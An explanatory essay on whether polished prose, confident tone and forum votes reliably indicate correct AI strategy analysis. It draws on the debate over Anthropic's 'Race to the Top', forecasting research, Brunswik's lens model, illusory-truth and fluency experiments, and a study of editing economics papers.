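# Prose quality, confident tone and forum votes as stand-ins for correct analysis of AI strategy

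## Judging AI strategy when outcomes arrive late or never

AI strategy analysis is argument about how artificial intelligence will develop and what people should do about it. Its questions include when AI systems will match human experts, whether governments should slow the technology down, and which companies a person worried about it should help or hinder. It differs from technical work on AI, where a researcher can test the claim that a model solves a set of problems by running the model. Some writers call the broadest part of the subject macrostrategy. The forum post *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* defines this as the study of how to use resources at the margin to get good outcomes from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It divides the work into estimates of single quantities, such as the date of AGI, and models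 that combine the estimates into advice.

Much of the argument about AI strategy appears in essays, newsletters and posts on the discussion sites LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote on posts. Readers can seldom look up whether a piece is right, so they rely on what they can easily see, which is the quality of its prose, the confidence of its tone and any votes it received. How much they should rely on these signals depends partly on why the answer is missing, as a dispute from late 2026 illustrates.

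### Does Anthropic's lead make AI safer?

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, presents itself as a careful developer in a dangerous field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives three reasons why he thinks its existence helps: rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its responsible practices attract talented staff and so push other companies to match them, and its detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and concludes that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He reports asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says that rivals almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He acknowledges that the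 effect is stronger when Anthropic is in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* starts from the same mechanism but opposes the strategy. He thinks Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a bad trade because it induces others to race too, while the safety standard it pulls them towards is still woefully inadequate. He points out that Amodei himself admits a company can raise its rivals' safety standards from second place, which weakens the case for leading. He also has a small worry about the hiring story, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise the practice whether or not it mattered to the decision.

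Both men accept that Anthropic speeds the field up and improves some of its rivals' conduct. They disagree about how large each effect is and how much danger the extra speed adds. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* describes a more general version of this tradeoff. Speeding up the labs that have better values makes it more likely that one of them builds AGI first, but it also worsens the race and leaves less time to solve the technical problem of making AGI safe.

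Even the direction of an effect can be hard to settle in theory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. The model doesn't directly address the case of one careful firm among careless ones, but it does show that a reader can accept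 every step of an argument about resources and risk and still not know whether more resources would raise or lower the risk until somebody works out which side of the critical number the real industry is on.

### Why the answer rarely comes back

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled practitioners, concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. AI strategists have very little opportunity to learn the regularities in their field.

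AI strategy is hard to judge by its outcomes partly because they arrive late. According to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, a proper test would mean collecting many long-range forecasts and then waiting ten years or more for the results. Checking old forecasts is quicker, but Open Philanthropy found many of them too imprecise to mark right or wrong. Others can't be checked in practice because the information is private or because nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more. A verdict on whether Anthropic's lead helped would also come after the decisions it should have informed.

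Forecasts can show some skill even when they look years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Predictability tended to fall with time, but at varying rates, and specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, though not on every topic. The researchers chose questions on which skill had a chance to show. *Long range subjective probability*, another version of the same study, contrasts naming the American president 25 years ahead, which would be far-fetched, with predicting national borders or GDP rankings, which change slowly. AI has few quantities that change so slowly, so the study is only weak evidence that long-range forecasts about AI can show similar skill.

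Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", and he cites occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead. Those occasions are evidence that Anthropic will give up commercial gains for its principles, but they don't show what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. There is better evidence for one link in his argument. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy on how it would assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The Race to the Top predicts this, but some of those companies might have written such policies anyway, and a written policy may not make a model safer.

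The same difficulty affects Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A later version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from recommendations it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the policy's own words, that situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI's analysts judged that whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

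History also supplies very few cases. *Playing in the dark*, a short EA Forum post that drew no comments, compares shaping the course of AI to poker. Its author puts a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player at something like five percent of the money wagered, and reckons that luck swamps skill below roughly a hundred thousand hands. Humanity plays the arrival of powerful AI once. (The post also has Philip Tetlock's work showing that the best forecasters drift towards chance a few years out. *Long range subjective probability* is more careful: his early project had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond three to five years.)

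A single outcome can be weak evidence about which analysis of AI strategy was right. Suppose, hypothetically, that one analyst thinks Anthropic's lead cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, another thinks it raises the chance from 10 to 15 percent, and an onlooker gives the two views even odds. The first analyst gives no catastrophe a probability of 0.95, and the second gives it 0.85. If decades pass without a catastrophe, the onlooker's confidence in the first analyst should rise from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent. A catastrophe, which everyone wants to avoid, would be stronger evidence and would cut that confidence to 25 percent.

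Some parts of a strategic argument can be checked sooner than others. A forecast that a model will reach a given score by a given month can be checked that month, and several widely read AI forecasts have now come due. A dated claim can still be hard to check. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because the claim is about what agents could do, a year without such an attack would not refute it. A good forecasting record also would not show that someone's strategic argument is correct, because a person can foresee what models will do and still misjudge how rival companies respond to one another.

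When strategists change their minds, it is often because they have thought more, not because of an outcome. In the comments on *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, its author estimated that going from AI without dramatic powers to AI, or whoever controls it, running the world would take about a year or two. The author later withdrew this estimate "after further reflection", though no event had shown it to be wrong, and gave a median of around 3.5 years, with a 90 percent range from 6 months to 15 years.

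### Stand-ins and the lens model

A stand-in is a visible feature of a text, such as its polish, tone or score, that a reader uses in place of checking whether the text is right. People in other fields also rely on what they can see when they can't observe what they care about. *Playing in the dark* gives an example from the Vietnam War. The analysts Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department tracked casualty statistics, sortie rates and kill ratios, which they could count. These figures improved, but the United States lost the war.

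Using a stand-in can be reasonable, and psychologists have a framework for telling good uses from bad ones. Egon Brunswik developed this framework, the lens model, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who wants to judge something they can't observe directly, the criterion, and has to infer it from available cues, as a forecaster infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. The cues stand between the person and the criterion like a lens. The strength of a cue's connection to the criterion is its validity, and the strength of its connection to the person's judgment is cue use. (Brunswik's followers write "ecological validity" and "cue utilization".) Accuracy, the correlation between judgments and the criterion, depends on both validity and cue use.

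Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to clinical judgment (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). In his 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their Rorschach inkblot responses. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Because Hammond had the test scores, he could also work out how closely each inkblot feature tracked IQ and how heavily each psychologist relied on it.

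An equation from the 1960s, which Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form, splits accuracy into parts:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is accuracy. R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s how well such a sum predicts the person's judgments. G is the correlation between those two predictions, so it is high when the person's weights are similar to the ones that best predict the truth. C is the correlation between the errors of the two predictions. If C is zero, the second term drops out and accuracy cannot exceed R_e. For example, if the visible features of essays predict correctness at only 0.3, a reader who weights them perfectly and consistently reaches an accuracy of only 0.3. To do better, the reader needs other evidence, such as the argument itself.

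Validity and use vary independently, and both are matters of degree. The table simplifies each to high or low, using the example of a patient who wants to know whether a doctor's diagnosis is right. The examples are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| | Patients rely on it | Patients ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closely tied to being right** | The doctor has specialist training in the complaint | How often the doctor's past diagnoses held up, which few patients ask about |
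| **Loosely tied to being right** | A warm, assured manner | The colour of the waiting-room walls |

Readers can go wrong by ignoring good evidence or by trusting bad evidence. Whether they make the second mistake when they judge AI strategy by prose quality, confidence and votes is an open question, and a harder one than Hammond's. His method needs a criterion to check judgments against, such as an IQ test score, and so do the many later studies pooled in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007). Most strategic claims have no equivalent. Researchers can measure how strongly readers respond to confident prose with an ordinary experiment, but to measure how often confident strategic prose is right they need outcomes that have not arrived. Evidence about cue use (how much readers rely on a signal) is therefore much easier to get than evidence about cue validity (how well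 the signal predicts correctness), and it is easy to mistake a strong finding about one for a finding about the other.

### Clear, persuasive, well argued, correct

People who praise an essay usually don't distinguish between clear, persuasive, well-argued and correct writing. An essay is clear if readers can tell what it claims, and persuasive if they believe the claim more after reading it, for whatever reason. It is well argued if the premises support the conclusion and the author answers the serious objections. It is correct if the claim is true.

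Clarity, sound argument, truth and persuasiveness are separate qualities, as the dispute over Anthropic shows. Amodei's statement that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" is clear, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If the complaint is fair, the passage is poorly argued, though the statement could still be true. Readers new to economics will find the Chicago model hard to read, but its conclusions follow from its assumptions. Those conclusions are correct about real companies only to the extent that real companies behave like the ones in the model. Persuasiveness also depends on the audience, so an essay can win over Anthropic's admirers and irritate its critics without being any more or less correct.

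A good argument is normally evidence that its conclusion is correct, and following the reasoning is a better way to judge it than counting votes. But an argument is only as reliable as its premises, and in AI strategy many premises depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Two careful writers can therefore argue well for opposite conclusions, at least one of which is wrong.

### The three forums

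Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on how to reason well. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it. AI is now one of its main subjects, and its contributors range from hobbyists to people who shape company policy. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for instance, is by someone who worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea behind such policies in 2023. That person used the site to explain the new version and answer questions.

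The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The forum covers global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Staff of charities and research groups, students and donors write there, and their discussion of AI is often about which projects to fund or which jobs to take.

The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. Many members do alignment research at AI companies, universities or nonprofits. Their posts also appear on LessWrong.

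On all three sites, votes help decide which posts and comments readers see first. This matters to people who work on AI risk because a high score can put their arguments in front of researchers, funders and prospective colleagues, while a low one may leave them unread. Newcomers may also take the top posts as a guide to what the field believes. Strategists at companies and institutes also discuss these questions in private, without votes.

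## Processing fluency and the feeling that a claim is true

Processing fluency is the felt ease of taking in information. For more than 25 years, psychologists have tested the idea that people treat this ease as a sign of truth. If they do, good prose could make a claim about AI strategy seem truer without making it more likely to be right. The experiments support the idea well when the ease comes from repetition, but only weakly when it comes from the sources that most resemble good writing.

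### Ease, familiarity, comprehension and liking

Fluency is a feeling about one's own thinking. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* distinguishes how easily people process something, how easy it feels, and the judgment they then make. Reading times measure the actual ease. Researchers rarely ask participants how easy the reading felt, partly because the question might change the judgment, so they usually infer the feeling.

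Familiarity is the sense of having met something before. Repetition increases both familiarity and fluency, so the two are hard to tell apart. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) discuss a proposal that fluency is the raw experience and familiarity is one way a person can interpret it.

Comprehension means correctly understanding what a text claims. Ease of reading doesn't guarantee it, and a reader can understand a proof exactly even after struggling through it.

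Liking is a separate response, though ease of processing seems to increase it too. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, lists an experiment in which people found drawings prettier when they were easier to process. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that the idea that beauty signals truth is so appealing because people base both judgments partly on ease. Vogel, Silva and colleagues, in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, propose that ease of understanding matters more for judgments of truth and ease of seeing matters more for judgments of beauty. If they are right, a handsome layout could make a post more attractive without making it more believable.

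### How ease could turn into belief

On the standard account, a sentence is easier to process when, for example, it is clearly printed or the reader has seen it before. The reader feels this ease but doesn't notice where it came from. Because they are wondering at that moment whether the sentence is true, they take the ease as a sign that it is.

On this account, ease should matter most when it contrasts with difficulty, and *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites work in which the effect appeared reliably only when participants saw easy and hard items together. Readers who notice the source of the ease should discount it. And if people have learned to link ease with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), participants learned to associate high fluency with falseness, though the link was harder to reverse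 with repeated statements than with statements in clearer colours.

One explanation is that people learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, because true statements really are easier to process. Psychologists tested whether true statements are easier to process in five experiments with 712 participants. In the first, participants judged true statements easier to read than false ones. A larger, preregistered replication found the same, except when participants didn't know whether the statements were true. Participants also found true calculations easier to read and to listen to than false ones. A final experiment found that familiarity did not account for the difference.

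So ease of processing seems to follow what a reader already believes. It is a fair guide to the truth where most people's beliefs are right, as in simple arithmetic. On an unsettled question, such as whether Anthropic's lead makes AI safer, a claim would feel easy to readers who already agree with it. In the lens model's terms, the validity of ease as a cue would be high for sums and perhaps close to zero for strategy. The experiments did not use strategic claims, so the conclusion about strategy is an extrapolation.

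Trusting repeated claims more can also be sensible when the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which doing so improves accuracy. For example, suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, and a listener starts with even odds. One answer raises the listener's confidence in it to 90 percent. If the source gives the same answer again, and its errors are independent, confidence rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. If the second answer merely copies the first, it should add nothing. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* notes that advertisers can exploit the habit of believing repeated claims by repeating misleading statements until consumers start to believe them.

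### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has seen it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues demonstrated the effect. Participants judged plausible statements, some true and some false (one false statement was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies"). Two and four weeks later, they judged a mix of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

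The fullest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The uncorrected estimate is 0.57 (95 percent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64), according to the review's *Supplementary Information*.

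Small studies, however, reported larger effects than precise ones, which can happen when small studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this pattern by estimating what a study with no sampling error would find, and the effect fell to 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that people rate the average repeated statement above about 64 percent of new ones, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The correction is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do, so the second decimal place is unreliable, but an effect of some size clearly exists.

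How participants first met a statement made a large difference to the result:

| First encounter or material | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Participants did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Participants only read or heard it | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| A cue marked it as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
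| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue marked it as true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Claims, such as political or advertising claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |

People who ask whether a statement is true when they first see it are much less swayed by seeing it again, though this protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Repetition helps false claims about as much as true ones. These findings come from comparing groups of studies that differ in other ways too, and all the factors that Ye and colleagues coded explain only about 37 percent of the variation between studies.

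Ye and colleagues found no clear decline in the illusory truth effect over longer delays. But Henderson's doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew. Her design is better suited to the question, because Ye and colleagues had to compare studies that differed in many ways besides delay.

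Two exclusions in the meta-analysis matter for arguments about AI. It left out studies in which participants encountered a statement several times before judging it. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study with up to 27 repetitions, in which the second encounter produced the largest gain in perceived truth and later ones added little. The meta-analysis also left out studies that asked whether people agreed with a statement instead of whether it was true. It did include 12 effect sizes for statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions and meaningless sentences, and their average g was 0.31. Claims about AI strategy are more like these statements than like trivia, although 12 effect sizes is a small sample.

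Psychologists also disagree about whether fluency fully explains the effect of repetition. *Illusory implications* contrasts the fluency account with Gilbert's proposal that people believe any idea they entertain and must later "unbelieve" it. Ye and colleagues discuss a referential theory, in which repetition makes a statement seem more coherent by strengthening the connections in memory between the things it mentions. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) fitted a model to response times and found that people read repeated questions faster, leaned towards answering "true" and, on one analysis, built up evidence for that answer more quickly. Easier reading may therefore be only part of the explanation, and findings about repetition do not automatically apply to every other kind of fluency.

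### Print, wording and sentence structure

Researchers test fluency without repetition by showing statements once and varying how easy they are to read. *Processing of veracity cues* summarises a 1999 experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz did this with colour. Participants read true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. They judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often, regardless of whether they were true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

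In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) could not reproduce a 2008 finding that a sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements raised judgments of truth. They ran two online experiments modelled on the 2008 study, varying the colour contrast and the length of the runs before each switch. Neither the contrast nor the switch affected judgments, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which indicates that they were easier to process. After pooling their experiments with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

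Wording is closer to what writers control. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people believe concrete sentences more than abstract ones. Participants rated "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" as more probably true than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", though both are false because Lessing wrote it. In theory, a verb like "wrote" calls up a vivid image that "is by" does not, so the study tests vividness as well as ease. The average difference between the two versions was 0.48 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants, but only 46 people took part, and the confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78.

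Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and advice from one of the original researchers. Participants rated trivia statements, half of them true, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and each participant saw only one version of a given statement. The effect was 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) among 246 students in Britain and the United States, and 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) among 220 people online. An effect of that size could still be real, but it would be less than half of what the original study reported. In her thesis, Henderson recommends scepticism about other truth effects that rest on subtle changes to a text.

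Of the features varied in these experiments, sentence structure is the closest to prose style. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, wrote simple and complex versions of trivia statements. In their first two experiments, participants judged repeated statements truer, as usual. They read simple sentences faster than complex ones but did not judge them truer. For a third experiment, Schmidt and Heck improved the statements and made them equal in length, and participants were slightly more likely to judge the simple ones true. Drawing attention to the complexity did not change the size of this effect. Under the standard account, it might have reduced the effect, because readers who notice why a sentence feels hard should stop letting the difficulty lower their judgment of its truth.

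The review of health materials lists an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. Few posts on AI strategy rhyme, though some of their slogans are similarly catchy.

### Does prior knowledge protect readers?

Lisa Fazio and colleagues argued in a 2015 paper, "Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth", that repetition can sway even people who know the answer. They showed people true and false statements, some about widely known facts and others about obscure ones, and repeated some of the statements. They then compared two models of how people answer.

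In both models K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that the person relies on fluency and so answers "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither applies. The models differ in what comes first. The probability that someone calls a false statement true is:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) · F + (1 − K) · (1 − F) · G

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G

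Suppose K is 0.8 and G is 0.5. For a new statement, F is zero and both models give a 10 percent chance of error. If repetition raises F to 0.2, the chance of error rises to 12 percent on the knowledge-first model and 28 percent on the fluency-first model. Data from Fazio and colleagues fitted the fluency-first model but not the knowledge-first model.

That result is now in dispute. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that the two models performed about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish the models, favoured knowledge first. A month later Schmidt and Heck published three more experiments and cautiously supported fluency first, but they could not reject a modified knowledge-first model in which people know more about the true statements than about the false ones. They also found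 that F changed when they told participants that more or fewer of the statements were true. It is not obvious why this would change how much people rely on ease, so F may not measure only fluency.

This dispute doesn't matter for many questions in AI strategy. When nobody has the answer stored in memory, K is zero, and both equations reduce to F + (1 − F) · G. The models make different predictions about how people judge a checkable detail, such as which company published the first policy on catastrophic risk, but the same prediction about how they judge whether that policy made anyone safer. Expertise could still help in ways that neither model includes, for instance by supplying objections to a claim.

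### A slogan met often and a fine post read once

Over a year, a reader might see dozens of posts claiming, in slightly different words, that a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer. This is close to the experiments on repetition. Paraphrasing doesn't seem to weaken the effect of repetition on how true a claim seems (g was 0.63 for paraphrases, from only 16 effect sizes, and 0.36 for exact repetition, and the difference was not statistically significant). The effect is also about as large online as in the laboratory. So the reader will probably find the claim somewhat truer than they did at first, with most of the increase coming early.

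How much truer a repeated claim feels depends on how the reader encountered it. Someone skimming posts resembles the participants who only read the statements. Someone who stops to ask whether the claim holds up, or who sees a convincing rebuttal in the comments, is more like the participants for whom the effect shrank or reversed. The extra belief isn't necessarily a mistake, because agreement among writers who reached the claim independently is evidence for it. But if they all took it from one influential essay, their agreement is little more evidence than the essay alone.

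There is much less evidence that good prose makes a post more convincing on a single reading than that repetition makes a claim feel true. The closest experiments varied the colour, wording or structure of single sentences, mostly trivia, and found small, inconsistent or no effects. None tested a whole essay, in which polish is mixed with examples, structure and argument. Thousands of fluent words might have a larger effect than one simple sentence, or the argument might give readers enough to go on that ease of reading hardly matters. The repetition experiments did not test whether elegant prose misleads readers about AI through processing fluency, so their results are not strong evidence that it does.

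Repetition could still help a well-written post indirectly. Many essays state their thesis in the title, the opening and the conclusion, so a reader reads it several times in one sitting. A good phrase is also easy to quote, so other writers may repeat it in their own posts and turn it into a slogan. Both routes are plausible, but neither is an effect of polish on a single reading. Experiments with edited research papers test that effect more closely.

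## Good writing as a sign of good research, before and after language models

Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, tested how polish affects expert readers. They took 30 economics papers by PhD students in New Zealand, improved only the writing, and showed the original and edited versions to different experts.

### Thirty papers, with and without an editor

The students got free language editing in return for letting the researchers use their papers. Of the 22 who took part, only four were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, one improving its structure and the other its sentences. They concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors weren't economists and had instructions not to alter the content, and the students checked that the edits hadn't changed the meaning.

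Eighteen writing experts, such as copywriters and technical writers, then rated the writing. They preferred the edited versions on every measure and rated their overall writing quality 0.60 standard deviations higher, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Thirty economists with PhDs, four of them journal editors, judged the papers as research. Each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never both versions of the same paper. The economists didn't know that some papers had been edited, and when Feld and colleagues asked them at the end what the study was about, only six guessed that it was about writing. The table gives the average effect of editing on their judgments, with approximate intervals of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

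| What the economists judged | Effect of editing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Chance they would accept it for a general conference (59% for originals) | +8.4 percentage points | 3.2 to 13.7 |
| Chance of publication in a good journal (33% for originals) | +4.1 points | 0.2 to 7.9 |
| Chance they would reject it as an editor without sending it to referees (48% for originals) | −5.1 points | −11.7 to 1.5 |
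| Quality of the writing | +0.20 standard deviations | −0.01 to 0.40 |

Editing raised ratings of overall quality by about 0.4 points out of 10, although the research itself had not changed. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to twice that size. Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for badly written papers, which seemed to gain more (0.29 standard deviations, against 0.12 for the others), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

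The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. This is similar to how a conference committee screens submissions, and perhaps to how a busy reader decides whether to upvote a forum post, but it is far less thorough than full refereeing. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would hold if they read the papers carefully.

There are two other reasons for caution. Lines and Ross work for the consultancy that did the editing, and Feld sometimes freelances as a language editor, so all three have an interest in finding that writing matters, though they preregistered the experiment and published their data. In the only earlier experiment of this kind that they found, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in 1980 without changing their content, and experts rated the better-written versions less favourably. Feld and colleagues used a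 larger sample, professional editors and whole papers rather than single sections, so their result deserves more weight.

### Bias, or merit made visible?

The higher ratings could be evidence of bias, since the research was the same. If so, readers take a smooth introduction as a sign of a competent researcher and rate the paper higher whatever it contains.

The same result could also mean that readers underrated the original versions. A reader with four and a half minutes may miss the contribution of a badly organised paper but find it in the edited version, in which case the higher rating is more accurate. Feld and colleagues add that writing is an important part of a paper's quality, because other scientists and policymakers have to understand the paper. If so, part of the increase is a correct response to the better writing, since the readers were asked to rate quality.

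They cite a 2021 experiment by Freeling and colleagues that fits both accounts. Undergraduates who read better-written abstracts understood them better and felt more confident that they had understood them.

Average ratings can't show which account is right, because both predict an increase. But the accounts make different predictions for sound and flawed papers. Suppose researchers took a set of sound papers and planted a serious error in half of them, such as a comparison that doesn't support the causal claim. Editors would then polish half of the sound papers and half of the flawed ones, and economists would rate them all without knowing which were flawed or polished. The ratings below are hypothetical.

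| | Original | Edited, if polish is a stand-in | Edited, if clarity reveals merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Flawed papers | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Editing raises the average by 0.4 points in both scenarios, roughly the increase Feld and colleagues found. If readers treat polish as a stand-in for quality, sound papers stay one point ahead of flawed ones. If clarity reveals merit, the gap grows to 2.2 points, because readers can see the flawed papers' mistakes and the sound papers' strengths more easily. The gap could also shrink, which would mean that good prose hides mistakes.

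Researchers could run a similar experiment without planted errors. They would ask specialists to spend days on each paper, then compare the specialists' verdicts with the quick ratings. The specialists would have to work mostly from the data and code, since the prose might sway them too.

This design would also work for AI strategy analysis. Nobody can say yet whether Anthropic's lead makes AI safer, but a researcher can take an essay on the subject, insert a faulty calculation or a citation that doesn't support its claim, and test whether polished prose makes readers more or less likely to catch it. That would measure how well readers spot bad arguments, but not whether a well-argued conclusion is true.

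### What better forecasters write

Unlike the economists' ratings, forecasts in tournaments can be checked against what happened. Forecasters give probabilities for events and often explain their reasons in a few sentences, so researchers can test whether any features of these explanations correlate with accuracy.

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public site with questions such as whether Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul by a certain date. They scored forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 5 percent forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0025, and a 60 percent forecast scores 0.36. Because people choose their own questions, the researchers adjusted each score for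 how well everyone else did on the same question. Their final dataset had 55,099 written forecasts by 2,284 people, and they compared the texts of the best 500 forecasters with those of the worst 500.

The better forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 words or symbols per forecast against 47 for the worse ones. They also hedged more, quoted outside sources more often, used more numbers and less emotional language, and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. In a statistical model trained to tell the groups apart, phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" predicted the better forecasters, and phrases such as "there will be" predicted the worse ones.

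Their texts were also harder to read, according to two standard readability formulas. This looks like the opposite of the lesson from the editing experiment, but the formulas don't measure clarity. The version that Feld and colleagues used, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

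This score depends only on the length of sentences and words, so shuffling the words within every sentence would turn the text into gibberish without changing the score. Complexity and clarity are related, and the editors in New Zealand did lower the average grade of the introductions from 15.3 to 14.7. But complex prose can still be clear, and a forecaster who cites a statistic and then gives a reason to distrust it needs longer sentences than one who only states an answer.

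In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues searched forecasters' explanations for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often a thing happens. On a question about whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017, which is a start on a comparison class. The researchers trained software to detect comparison classes, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of human raters.

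They also measured what psychologists call dialectical complexity, the degree to which a text weighs competing views against each other. They contrasted it with elaborative complexity, which means giving many reasons for one side. They summarized the difference by saying that a dialectical writer uses more "howevers" and an elaborative writer more "moreovers".

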